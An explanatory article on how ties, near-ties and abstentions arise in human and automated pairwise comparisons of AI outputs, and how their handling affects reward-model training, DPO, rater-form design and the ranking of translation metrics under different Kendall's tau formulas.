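# Ties, near-ties and low-confidence comparisons in evaluating and training AI systems

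## What a tie is and why it matters

A tie is a comparison whose recorded result is that neither of two outputs is better than the other. In each comparison, two systems, or one system run twice, respond to the same input, and a person or a program judges which response is better. Developers of language models rely on such comparisons because qualities like good tone and clear explanation can't be checked against an answer key. Lambert (2026) also points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The method comes from psychology, where L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on it in 1927.

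Ties are common, but the measured rate depends on how they are counted and what raters are asked. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws make up roughly 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, raters comparing English answers called 96.0% of pairs a tie on safety but only 13.8% on overall quality. On naturalness, the tie rate was 2.5% for Hindi and 95.1% for French. The French answers may have been more alike, but such a wide gap suggests that the two groups of raters also meant different things by a tie.

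### From a rater's click to a trained model

An evaluator is anything that scores or compares outputs: a human rater, an automatic metric, an AI judge or a reward model. An automatic metric is a program that turns an output into a number, often by comparing it with a reference answer, as BLEURT does for translations. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score outputs or choose between them. Lambert reprints an early prompt for an AI judge with three possible verdicts: A, B or a tie. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer.

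*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) observes that benchmarks for reward models mostly pose a binary choice, while metrics typically return continuous scores. Two continuous scores are almost never equal, so anyone who wants ties from a metric has to choose a tie threshold, ε, and count two outputs as tied when their scores differ by ε or less. That choice affects meta-evaluation, which measures how well an evaluator agrees with reference judgements, usually made by people.

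Developers also use comparisons to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, has it write two answers to a prompt, and asks a rater to compare them. The rater may use a five-point form, which runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or an eight-point form, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. With either form, according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which answer the rater chose and discard how strongly the rater preferred it.

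The developer fits a reward model to many such records. The model in training, called the policy in reinforcement learning, then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. An optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No rater has to look at the new answers, so a preference that someone made up to complete the form can influence the policy on prompts that no person rated.

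### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward margin. Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The margin is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so A should win 69 comparisons in 100 and B the other 31. Those two numbers add up to 100, which leaves nothing for a tie. Equal scores do not help: the margin is then 0 and the model predicts 50 wins for each side. Two identical answers that draw 100 honest ties are, under this model, an impossible result. (Statisticians have had versions with a third outcome since the 1960s.)

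Training the reward model means lowering the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the records. Suppose two answers deserve a tie and the reward model currently scores them the same, but the form has no tie option, so the rater picks A at random. When the scores are equal, the loss has a slope of −0.5 with respect to their difference. Training therefore pushes them apart about ten times as hard as it would for a pair that the model already separates by 3 points in the right direction, where the slope is −0.047. Random choices on many similar pairs partly cancel, but raters who settle every toss-up in favor of the longer answer will build a preference for length into the reward model.

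Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy already implies a reward: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is a constant β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than a frozen reference model does. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss for a prompt x with a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l:

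loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here π is the probability under the policy, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. Like Bradley-Terry, DPO requires every pair to have a winner, so it makes no allowance for ties. The developers of Llama 3 dealt with this by discarding pairs with similar responses, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). That paper tests modified losses that accept ties.

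### Five situations behind one label

Evaluators produce ties, or weak and unstable preferences, for at least five reasons, and a dataset that stores only the verdict loses the reason.

The simplest reason for a tie is that the outputs are equal. If someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and one model replies "100 °C" and the other "It boils at 100 °C", a tie is the correct verdict. Easy factual questions seem to produce many such pairs. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 Arena queries for difficulty and objectivity, and found draws 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. However, people who are asked to rate replies do not reliably give equal ones the same rating. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, had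 received ratings across the entire scale. Converting such ratings into preference pairs will create false preferences between equal replies.

Sometimes one output is better than another, but the gap is smaller than the evaluator's resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. Suppose two models are asked why the sky is blue. One writes "Air scatters blue light more than red" and the other writes "Air molecules scatter shorter wavelengths more strongly, so blue light reaches you from every direction". A physics teacher might prefer the longer answer, but a judge that gives whole marks out of ten may well give both an 8. Rao and Kupper, whose 1967 model Chen and colleagues adapt, wrote of a "threshold of sensory perception" below which a person declares a tie. Comparisons near that threshold are near-ties, in which the quality gap is small relative to the evaluator's error and a second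 look could easily reverse the verdict. A tie is a fair record of such a pair, but only for that evaluator at that resolution.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows how much the tie rate depends on the method of judging. The judge in that study used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. When separate scoring had tied two answers but one was in fact better, the judge picked one in direct comparison 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, which indicates that most of those ties came from the coarse scale.

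Instructions can also make a judge less sensitive to differences between responses. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told AI judges to put correctness first and ignore citation formatting, then showed them pairs of responses with the same final answer, where one response lacked a step of the supporting evidence. Human annotators rated 9% of these pairs as ties, compared with 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

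The evidence conflicts on whether ties are a sign that two models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for pairs of models whose decisive votes split almost evenly, nearly double the overall median. But Tang and colleagues found that the distance between two models' ratings hardly predicted a draw. The results may differ partly because the first compares whole pairs of models and the second compares single votes.

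A person may also have no preference between two outputs because each has an advantage that the other lacks. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If two travel assistants each recommended one of the cities, a person might prefer neither plan. Philosophers use the small improvement test to check whether that person finds the plans equal. If so, the person would prefer the Lisbon plan once it became ten euros cheaper. A person who still has no preference did not find the plans equal, and Wang calls such options incommensurable. More information may not help, because the difficulty is in deciding how to trade money against architecture.

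*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) similarly distinguishes conflict from indifference. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides, while someone deciding between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no real reason to prefer either. A forced choice doesn't record whether the person was conflicted or indifferent.

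When two outputs have offsetting advantages, it is sensible to ask about each dimension separately and to abstain on the overall verdict, unless the instructions specify how to weigh the dimensions. Separate questions seem to produce clearer ties. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared mathematical proofs on five dimensions and regularly preferred one proof on some dimensions and the other on the rest. When two proofs were similar on a dimension, both annotators independently recorded a tie on it.

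Raters can also disagree when each of them is sure. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, which one model answered in 356 words and another in 53. Some people want the detail, while others want a short reply. If two of four raters choose each answer, the average is 0.5, the same as if all four had called it a tie. But recording a tie would misreport all four, since each had a preference. It is better to use a soft label, which records the preference as a probability. The label would be 0.5 here, or 0.6 if six raters in ten had chosen the long answer.

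Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples across two datasets, and traced more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The second figure comes from the researchers' hand-coding, and they agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Finally, the rater may be unable to tell which answer is better. For example, one model may say that 1,000,003 is prime and another that it is not. Only one can be right (the number is prime), so a tie on correctness would be false whatever the rater believes, and a rater who cannot check should abstain instead of recording one.

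### Why a tie and an abstention need separate boxes

A tie is a verdict that two outputs are equal, as far as the evaluator can tell. An abstention is a refusal to give a verdict. A tie commonly counts as half a win for each side, while an abstention adds nothing to either side and lowers coverage, the share of comparisons on which the evaluator gives a verdict.

The way a study handles "cannot assess" answers can change its result. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, gave its human reviewers that option, and one reviewer used it for correctness on eight items. Without those items, one system led another in correctness by 0.142, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.283. After the reviewer rated them, the lead fell to 0.117 and the interval ran from −0.023 to 0.258. That interval includes zero, so the study could no longer rule out that the two systems were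 equally correct.

Counting every undecided response as half a vote can be misleading. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives the example of a hypothetical survey on which of two patients should receive a kidney, with 4 votes for X, 5 for Y and 7 for indecision. Half-votes make Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5, but this assumes that the undecided people would have split evenly if they had to choose. In the study itself, 62 people answered 15 such questions with the option to express indecision, and another 60 had to choose a patient each time. The study concluded that indecision is not the same as random choice.

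Having an evaluator report a probability instead of a verdict solves part of the problem. If the evaluator is well calibrated, verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But it might report 50% because the outputs are equally good, because people disagree about which is better, or because it doesn't know, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Anyone who builds evaluators or trains models with them faces three questions. The first is how the handling of ties changes which evaluator looks best. A metric that never returns a tie cannot match a human tie, so its rank may depend on whether the scoring rule counts ties. The second is whether an evaluator should abstain when its confidence is low, or always pick a winner and report the margin. The third is how doubtful labels affect the models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork, a leading reward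 model at the time, gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 0.84 on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, and 0.76 on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

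## Collecting human comparisons: whether to offer a tie

The rater's form limits what a dataset can record about a doubtful pair. In 2024 Chen and colleagues observed that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties on purpose. Chatbot Arena, where the public votes and draws are common, was an exception. Companies that test consumer products face the same choice, and the current industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), permits forms with or without a "no preference" option.

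### What each form keeps and loses

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | The direction of every preference, however slight | Whether the rater had a preference at all |
| A, B or tie | Which pairs the rater did not separate | The direction of any slight leaning, and the reason for the tie |
| A, B, both good or both bad | Whether the tied outputs are any use | The direction of any slight leaning |
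| Graded scale, from "slightly" to "much better" | The strength of the preference | Ties, if the scale has no midpoint |
| Several raters per pair | How far people disagree | Breadth, since the same budget covers fewer pairs |

Chatbot Arena has had separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". Suppose someone asks for the dose of a medicine and both models give the same dangerous answer. A form with a single tie button would record that pair the same way as two correct answers, though a developer might want to train on the correct answers and discard the dangerous ones.

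A graded scale is most informative when several raters use it on the same pair. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) had people compare code snippets on a six-point scale, and measured disagreement as the average difference in score across all pairs of raters. Four raters who answer 3, 3, 4 and 4 have the same average (3.5) and the same two-to-two vote as four who answer 1, 1, 6 and 6. But the disagreement score is 0.67 for the first group and 3.33 for the second, so it distinguishes a near-tie from strong disagreement.

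Another way to measure the strength of a preference is to score each output separately, but people can miss small differences this way, as AI judges do. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), viewers who had to pick the better of two images chose the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time. A rating scale was significantly worse at detecting the difference.

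### Do people use a tie option to save effort?

The classic argument against a third option comes from survey research. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents were most attracted to a no-opinion option, as were people who put little effort into answering. Offering the option shrank the usable sample without improving the answers. Krosnick and colleagues called it satisficing when people who have an opinion skip the work of forming an answer.

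Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that explanation. Removing a "don't know" option should pull the results toward 50–50 if people without opinions then guess at random, but should leave the balance alone if the option mainly attracts people who do have opinions. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option, which accounted for nearly all of that group's 15% non-answers. On average, the balance of opinion differed between the two groups by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

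The effect was larger than the average suggests among people who knew little about a hard question. When "don't know" was available, 39% of the least politically knowledgeable respondents who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax. Without that option, the split was almost even. The same group did not move toward 50–50 on three of the other questions, so guessing can't explain everything. Still, a rater who has to compare two technical answers without being able to check them is in much the same position as a respondent who doesn't know what the estate tax is.

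Letting people skip questions does not replace giving them a visible "don't know" option. Everyone in the experiment could skip, but the group without that option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions.

### What a forced answer is worth

In two experiments, people made the same kind of comparison with and without being forced to choose, and their answers could be checked against an outside standard. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (2023), Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues asked 254 crowdworkers which of two images contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had 302 to 340. Each worker judged 40 pairs with a "not sure" option and 40 without it, in random order.

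The "not sure" option helped a little. When the researchers counted each "not sure" as half right and half wrong, the share of correct answers correlated more strongly with the true size of the gap than under forced choice (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.83). Workers also rated the task slightly less mentally demanding, though their overall workload scores did not differ.

However, the raw counts show that forced guesses contained information. After excluding unreliable workers, Jenadeleh and colleagues had 9,332 answers in each format. When workers could answer "not sure", they did so 931 times and gave 6,092 right answers and 2,309 wrong ones. Without that option, they gave 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones. About 65% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

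Workers also rarely chose "not sure" when they were guessing. When the images had 300 and 302 dots, they chose it only 14% of the time, although those who picked an image were right just 210 times out of 400. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that people report preferences between identical products even when they can answer "no preference". Adding some identical pairs to a labeling task is an inexpensive way to measure how often raters do this.

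Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had crowdworkers decide which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. They collected at least three judgments on each of 792 pairs in each format, and compared the combined verdicts with grades from TREC, a program that evaluates search engines using trained assessors. Where the TREC grades gave one page the edge, the two formats did as follows:

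| Crowd's verdict | Forced choice | With a tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Right page | 81% | 62% |
| Tie | – | 31% |
| Wrong page | 19% | 7% |

With a tie option, 90% of the crowd's decisive verdicts were right. The same subtraction as for the dots suggests that forced choices on the tied pairs would have been right about 62% of the time. That accuracy is too low to trust for any one pair but useful across many pairs.

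Hui and Berberich concluded that forced choice gives better data, and their workers agreed with each other much more without the tie option (a kappa of 0.498, against 0.253 with it). The workers disagreed mostly about how big a difference had to be to count. On the question of tie or no tie alone, kappa was 0.073. But which format agrees better with TREC depends on how one scores the pairs that TREC graded equal. If a forced answer is always wrong on those pairs, agreement is higher with the tie option, at a kappa of 0.419 against 0.358. Hui and Berberich instead counted half of those answers as right, which raised the kappa for forced choice to 0.530.

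Ties are also not transitive. When the crowd tied page A with B and B with C, it often did not tie A with C, and only 32% of triples with two or more ties were consistent. One would expect this if a tie means "too close to tell". A person might be unable to tell 300 dots from 312, or 312 from 324, and still see that 324 is more than 300. Anyone who infers some comparisons from others to save money should therefore not infer them from ties.

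### When guesses lean one way

Forced guesses do more harm when raters share a habit for making them. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe a rater who perceives some difference between two stimuli, picks one if the difference is large enough, and is otherwise undecided. Under forced choice,

P(picks the first) = P(judges the first better) + κ · P(undecided)

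where κ is the share of undecided cases in which the rater picks the first. Suppose two answers are equally good, 30% of raters judge each one better and 40% are undecided. If three quarters of the undecided choose whichever answer they saw first, that answer wins 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 60% of the votes. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether this was a habit or a real preference. In simulations, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recovered the true settings more accurately from three-option data, although those simulations took for granted that raters are sometimes undecided.

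A developer can shuffle the order of the answers so that a rater's habit of choosing the first one becomes harmless noise. Shuffling doesn't correct a habit of choosing the longer answer, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

Splitting ties evenly also introduces bias. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers said "no preference" when a difference was small, and counted each of those answers as half a vote for each side. The estimates became more precise but understated the real differences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) similarly assumes that raters who must break a tie do so at random. That is reasonable for equal outputs, but the results for dots and web pages suggest it is wrong for many near-ties.

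The best form would probably let raters record a tie and then ask which way they lean, if at all. This records a weak preference without treating it as a firm one. The form should also have a separate "cannot judge" option. According to *Scale sensitive response behavior*, people choose "don't know" for reasons other than ignorance, including a neutral view or mixed feelings when the form offers no middle answer. No experiment described here tested this combined form on AI outputs, so a developer should pilot it first.

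### Ten raters who split 6 to 4

Suppose ten raters must choose between two answers, and six choose A. A majority label would be the same if all ten had chosen A, and a tie label would be the same if all ten had found the answers equal. A soft label of 0.6 keeps the split but not the number of raters, so 600 votes out of 1,000 would produce the same label despite being much stronger evidence that raters prefer A.

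The soft label also doesn't record how many raters had a preference. Perhaps three preferred A, one preferred B, and the other six had no preference and split evenly because they had to choose. With a tie option, the dataset would show three votes for A, one for B and six ties.

Six votes for A out of ten are weak evidence that people prefer A. If all ten raters flipped coins, they would split 6–4 or more unevenly, in either direction, 75% of the time. The chance of exactly six votes for A is 0.21 if people have no preference and 0.25 if 60% of them prefer A, so the result favors a 60% preference over none by only about 1.2 to 1. A 95% confidence interval for the true share of people who prefer A runs from about 31% to 83%. If that share is 60%, a majority of ten raters will favor B 17% of the time, and the raters will split evenly another 20%. It would take about 200 raters to have an 80%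 chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from none at the 5% significance level.

Few developers will pay 200 people to judge one pair, and for training they don't need to. If 60% of people prefer answers that include an example, that preference will show up across thousands of pairs with one rater each. This is the best argument for forced choice, but averaging preserves raters' shared habits just as much as their real preferences.

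### What raters disagree about

Adding more raters will not settle a comparison when people want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets that keep each rater's judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers and could record a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the difference between the scores to measure preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

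The researchers could assign several causes to one pair, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
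| One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Reward models and AI judges of that period treated many of these disputes as clear wins. One reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 apart when raters strongly favored opposite answers, and 0.86 apart when most called it a tie. An AI judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and in 76.0% of those on which they were strongly split. When one answer complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model that consistently refuses such requests will therefore lose points on a question that divides people. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal evaluator would call these pairs ties, though a soft label would again describe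 them better.

Newer studies also find that much disagreement has causes beyond carelessness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models annotated text across 14 studies. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, much more on the texts that had divided the human annotators. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traced disagreements between mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores cannot reconcile. The choice of raters also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreements between groups of annotators on individual items, but these disagreements did not show up on small leaderboards.

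Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish raters who hold different opinions from raters who have none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same rater scored them more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces a better reward model. If two raters disagree but each gives the same answer on a repeat, they probably have different preferences, or they may be reading a word like "helpful" differently. Researchers can find out by asking them what they meant by it.

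## Scoring an evaluator when the human labels contain ties

Developers can use human comparisons to check a cheaper evaluator, such as an automatic metric or an AI judge. The obvious check is to count how often the evaluator picks the same winner as the raters. But when the raters record a tie, there is no winner to match, and the developer has to decide whether an evaluator that picks a winner has made a mistake.

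Machine translation researchers have worked this out in the most detail. They use metrics because they are cheap and fast, but still treat human evaluation as the gold standard (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025, *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*). Much of the work centers on WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run a yearly contest for metrics since 2008. A dozen or more systems translate the same texts, people score the translations, and the organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the human ones.

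From 2020, many of the human scores came from a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). A professional translator marks the errors in a translation, which usually gets 1 penalty point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Two flawless translations therefore tie at 0. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that in WMT's 2022 data, the human scores were equal for 53% of pairs of translations of the same text in English–German, 44% in English–Russian and 42% in Chinese–English.

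Most of these ties look genuine. In 48,000 of the 64,000 tied German pairs, neither translation had any errors. In the other 16,000, the translators marked errors that added up to the same score, as when one translation has a major error and the other has five minor ones. A reader might well prefer one of the two translations, so some of these ties may only reflect a coarse scale. The tie rate also depends on how scores are calculated. The translation company Unbabel divides each score by the length of the translation, and when Deutsch and colleagues did the same, the tie rate for English–Russian fell from 44% to 37%.

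### Counting agreement with and without ties

For any pair of translations, the human scores either have a winner or a tie, and so do the metric's scores. That gives five possible results:

| | Metric has a winner | Metric has a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have a winner | C (concordant) if it is the same winner, D (discordant) if not | T_m |
| Humans have a tie | T_h | T_hm |

The traditional way to combine these counts is Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the right order). Kendall's first version, from 1938, was C − D divided by the number of pairs. With that formula, even a metric that copies the human scores exactly can't reach 1 if some of them are equal. In 1945 Kendall published a correction, τ_b:

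τ_b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m) )

The first bracket counts the pairs that the metric did not tie, and the second counts the pairs that the humans did not tie. WMT's organizers wrote three variants of their own, named here after the year in which each first appeared:

τ_10 = (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m)

τ_13 = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ_14 = (C − D) / (C + D + T_m)

None of these formulas has T_hm in its numerator, so a metric gets no credit for a tie that the humans also recorded. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a plain accuracy that does give credit:

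acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

This is the share of all pairs on which the metric and the humans have the same result, whether that is a win for one side or a tie. The formulas handle ties as follows:

| Statistic | Only the metric ties | Only the humans tie | Both tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_b | Pulls the score toward 0 | Pulls the score toward 0 | Ignored |
| τ_10 | As bad as the wrong winner | Ignored | Ignored |
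| τ_13 | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| τ_14 | Halfway between right and wrong | Ignored | Ignored |
| acc_eq | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The WMT organizers left out human ties in 2010 because they did not want to penalize a metric for a small difference in its scores when the humans had found none. WMT later took its human scores from crowdworkers, and in 2017 the organizers used only pairs with a large gap between those scores because they did not trust the order of the rest. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties between expert scores deserve more trust, and that discarding them makes it impossible to tell which metrics can recognize when two translations are equally good.

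### An example with six translations

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations and two imaginary metrics. Suppose that higher scores are better.

- Human scores: h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]
- First metric: m1 = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1]
- Second metric: m2 = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

Six translations make 15 pairs. The first four have equal human scores, which accounts for 6 tied pairs and leaves 9 with a winner.

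The first metric ties the same 6 pairs as the humans. It also puts each of the last two translations above each of the first four, which makes 8 concordant pairs. Its only mistake is to reverse the last two. The second metric correctly orders all 9 pairs with a human winner, but it also ranks the four equal translations, which breaks 6 human ties. The table includes a third metric that copies the human scores. T_m is 0 for all three.

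| Metric | C | D | T_h | T_hm | τ_b | τ_10, τ_13 and τ_14 | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| m2 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.77 | 9/9 = 1 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Copy of h | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three WMT variants give m2 a perfect score, the same as they would give an exact copy of the human scores. Under τ_b, the metric with one mistake and the metric with six get almost the same score. Only acc_eq scores m1 clearly higher than m2.

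Whether m1 is the better metric depends on its use. Someone who wants to publish the best of the six translations should use m2, because it scores the humans' favorite highest, while m1 scores the runner-up highest. The six invented preferences do no harm there, because they only affect the order of the four translations tied for third. They would do harm if a developer turned m2's rankings into training data, since 6 of its 15 preferences would be false.

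### Which translations to compare

The tie rate also depends on which pairs go into the count. WMT has used three approaches:

- **Grouping by item** compares different systems' translations of the same source text, and averages the results over the texts.
- **Grouping by system** compares one system's translations of different texts, and averages over the systems.
- **No grouping** compares every translation with every other, whatever the text or system.

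In the English–German data, 53% of pairs were ties when grouped by item, compared with 35% when grouped by system and 34% without grouping. This makes sense because several systems often translate an easy sentence without errors, so their translations tie.

Whether the data are grouped by item can change which of two metrics ranks higher. Metric-X, a model trained to predict human scores, returns a decimal number and almost never produces ties. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, produces them often. On the English–Russian data grouped by item, GEMBA-GPT-4 had the highest acc_eq of 17 metrics and Metric-X ranked 10th. Without grouping, the human tie rate fell from 44% to 22%, Metric-X rose to first and GEMBA-GPT-4 dropped to 11th.

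Grouping by item is the natural choice for comparing several answers to one prompt. It also keeps a metric from raising its score just by detecting which texts are difficult. Difficult texts tend to get worse translations, so detecting difficulty predicts some of the differences between texts, but it doesn't help to choose between two translations of the same text.

### How the formula changed the 2022 ranking

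Deutsch and colleagues re-ranked the metrics from WMT's 2022 contest, together with the newer GEMBA prompts, under each formula. They also added a dummy metric that ties every pair. The table shows ranks out of 18 for English–German, grouped by item. COMET-22, like Metric-X, is a trained metric. MaTESe marks errors in a translation and adds up penalties for them, so it produces few distinct scores and many ties. In the last column, each metric uses the tie threshold, ε, that maximizes its accuracy.

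| Metric | Pairs it ties | τ_b | τ_10 | τ_13 | τ_14 | acc_eq | acc_eq with ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Always ties | 100% | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 18 |

GEMBA-GPT-4 is the best metric in the contest under τ_b and close to the worst under τ_10, even though its scores and the human ratings are the same in both cases. The rankings differ because the circumstances in which giving a tie helps a metric's result depend on the formula.

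If the humans preferred one translation, τ_10 penalizes a metric's tie as much as a wrong choice, and if the humans tied, it ignores the pair. Breaking a metric's ties at random can therefore never lower its score. When Deutsch and colleagues did this, MaTESe's score rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. GEMBA-GPT-3.5, the same prompt with an older model, rose from −0.344 to about 0.15. COMET-22 gained only about 0.005, because it had few ties to break. Random choices reflect no knowledge of German, so gains of about 0.5 or more show how inaccurately τ_10 had scored these metrics.

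τ_13 has the opposite fault. Tied pairs drop out, so a metric does best by ties on the pairs that it would probably get wrong. The two metrics with the most ties, apart from the dummy, take first and second place. With τ_14 a tie is worth the same as a coin flip on average, which removes both incentives, but a metric still earns nothing for recognizing that two translations are equal.

acc_eq does reward that, and in these data it rewards it so well that the dummy metric comes fourth. Since 53% of the human comparisons were ties, a metric that ties everything is right 53% of the time. Metric-X, which hardly ever ties, is right only 32.5% of the time. Few people would conclude that the dummy is the better judge of translations. That is why Deutsch and colleagues pair acc_eq with a threshold that lets every metric have ties. With it, Metric-X rises to 60.5% and first place, and the dummy falls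 to last.

Even so, the best metric beats the always-tie dummy by only about seven percentage points, and one metric, REUSE, does no better. An accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the human comparisons were ties, so anyone who reports acc_eq should also report the dummy's score.

Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer. They rely on their experiments and on the fact that it avoids the known faults of the older formulas. Unlike those formulas, acc_eq has the drawback of counting every disagreement equally. A metric that scores one of two equally good translations slightly higher is penalized as much as one that scores a terrible translation above an excellent one.

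### How a metric could gain from an undefined score

GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe rank high under τ_b partly because of a loophole. When a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, C, D and T_h are all 0, so τ_b is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. WMT's average by item left out any text with an undefined correlation.

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 on one text and 0 on a harder one, for an average of 0.4. If it gave all translations of the harder text the same score, only the first text would count, and its average would double to 0.8 even though it ranked the translations of neither text any better.

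Deutsch and colleagues tested this on Metric-X's scores by sorting them into a few equal-width bins, so that translations with similar scores became tied. With few bins, many texts dropped out and τ_b rose substantially, even though the binned scores contained less information than the originals.

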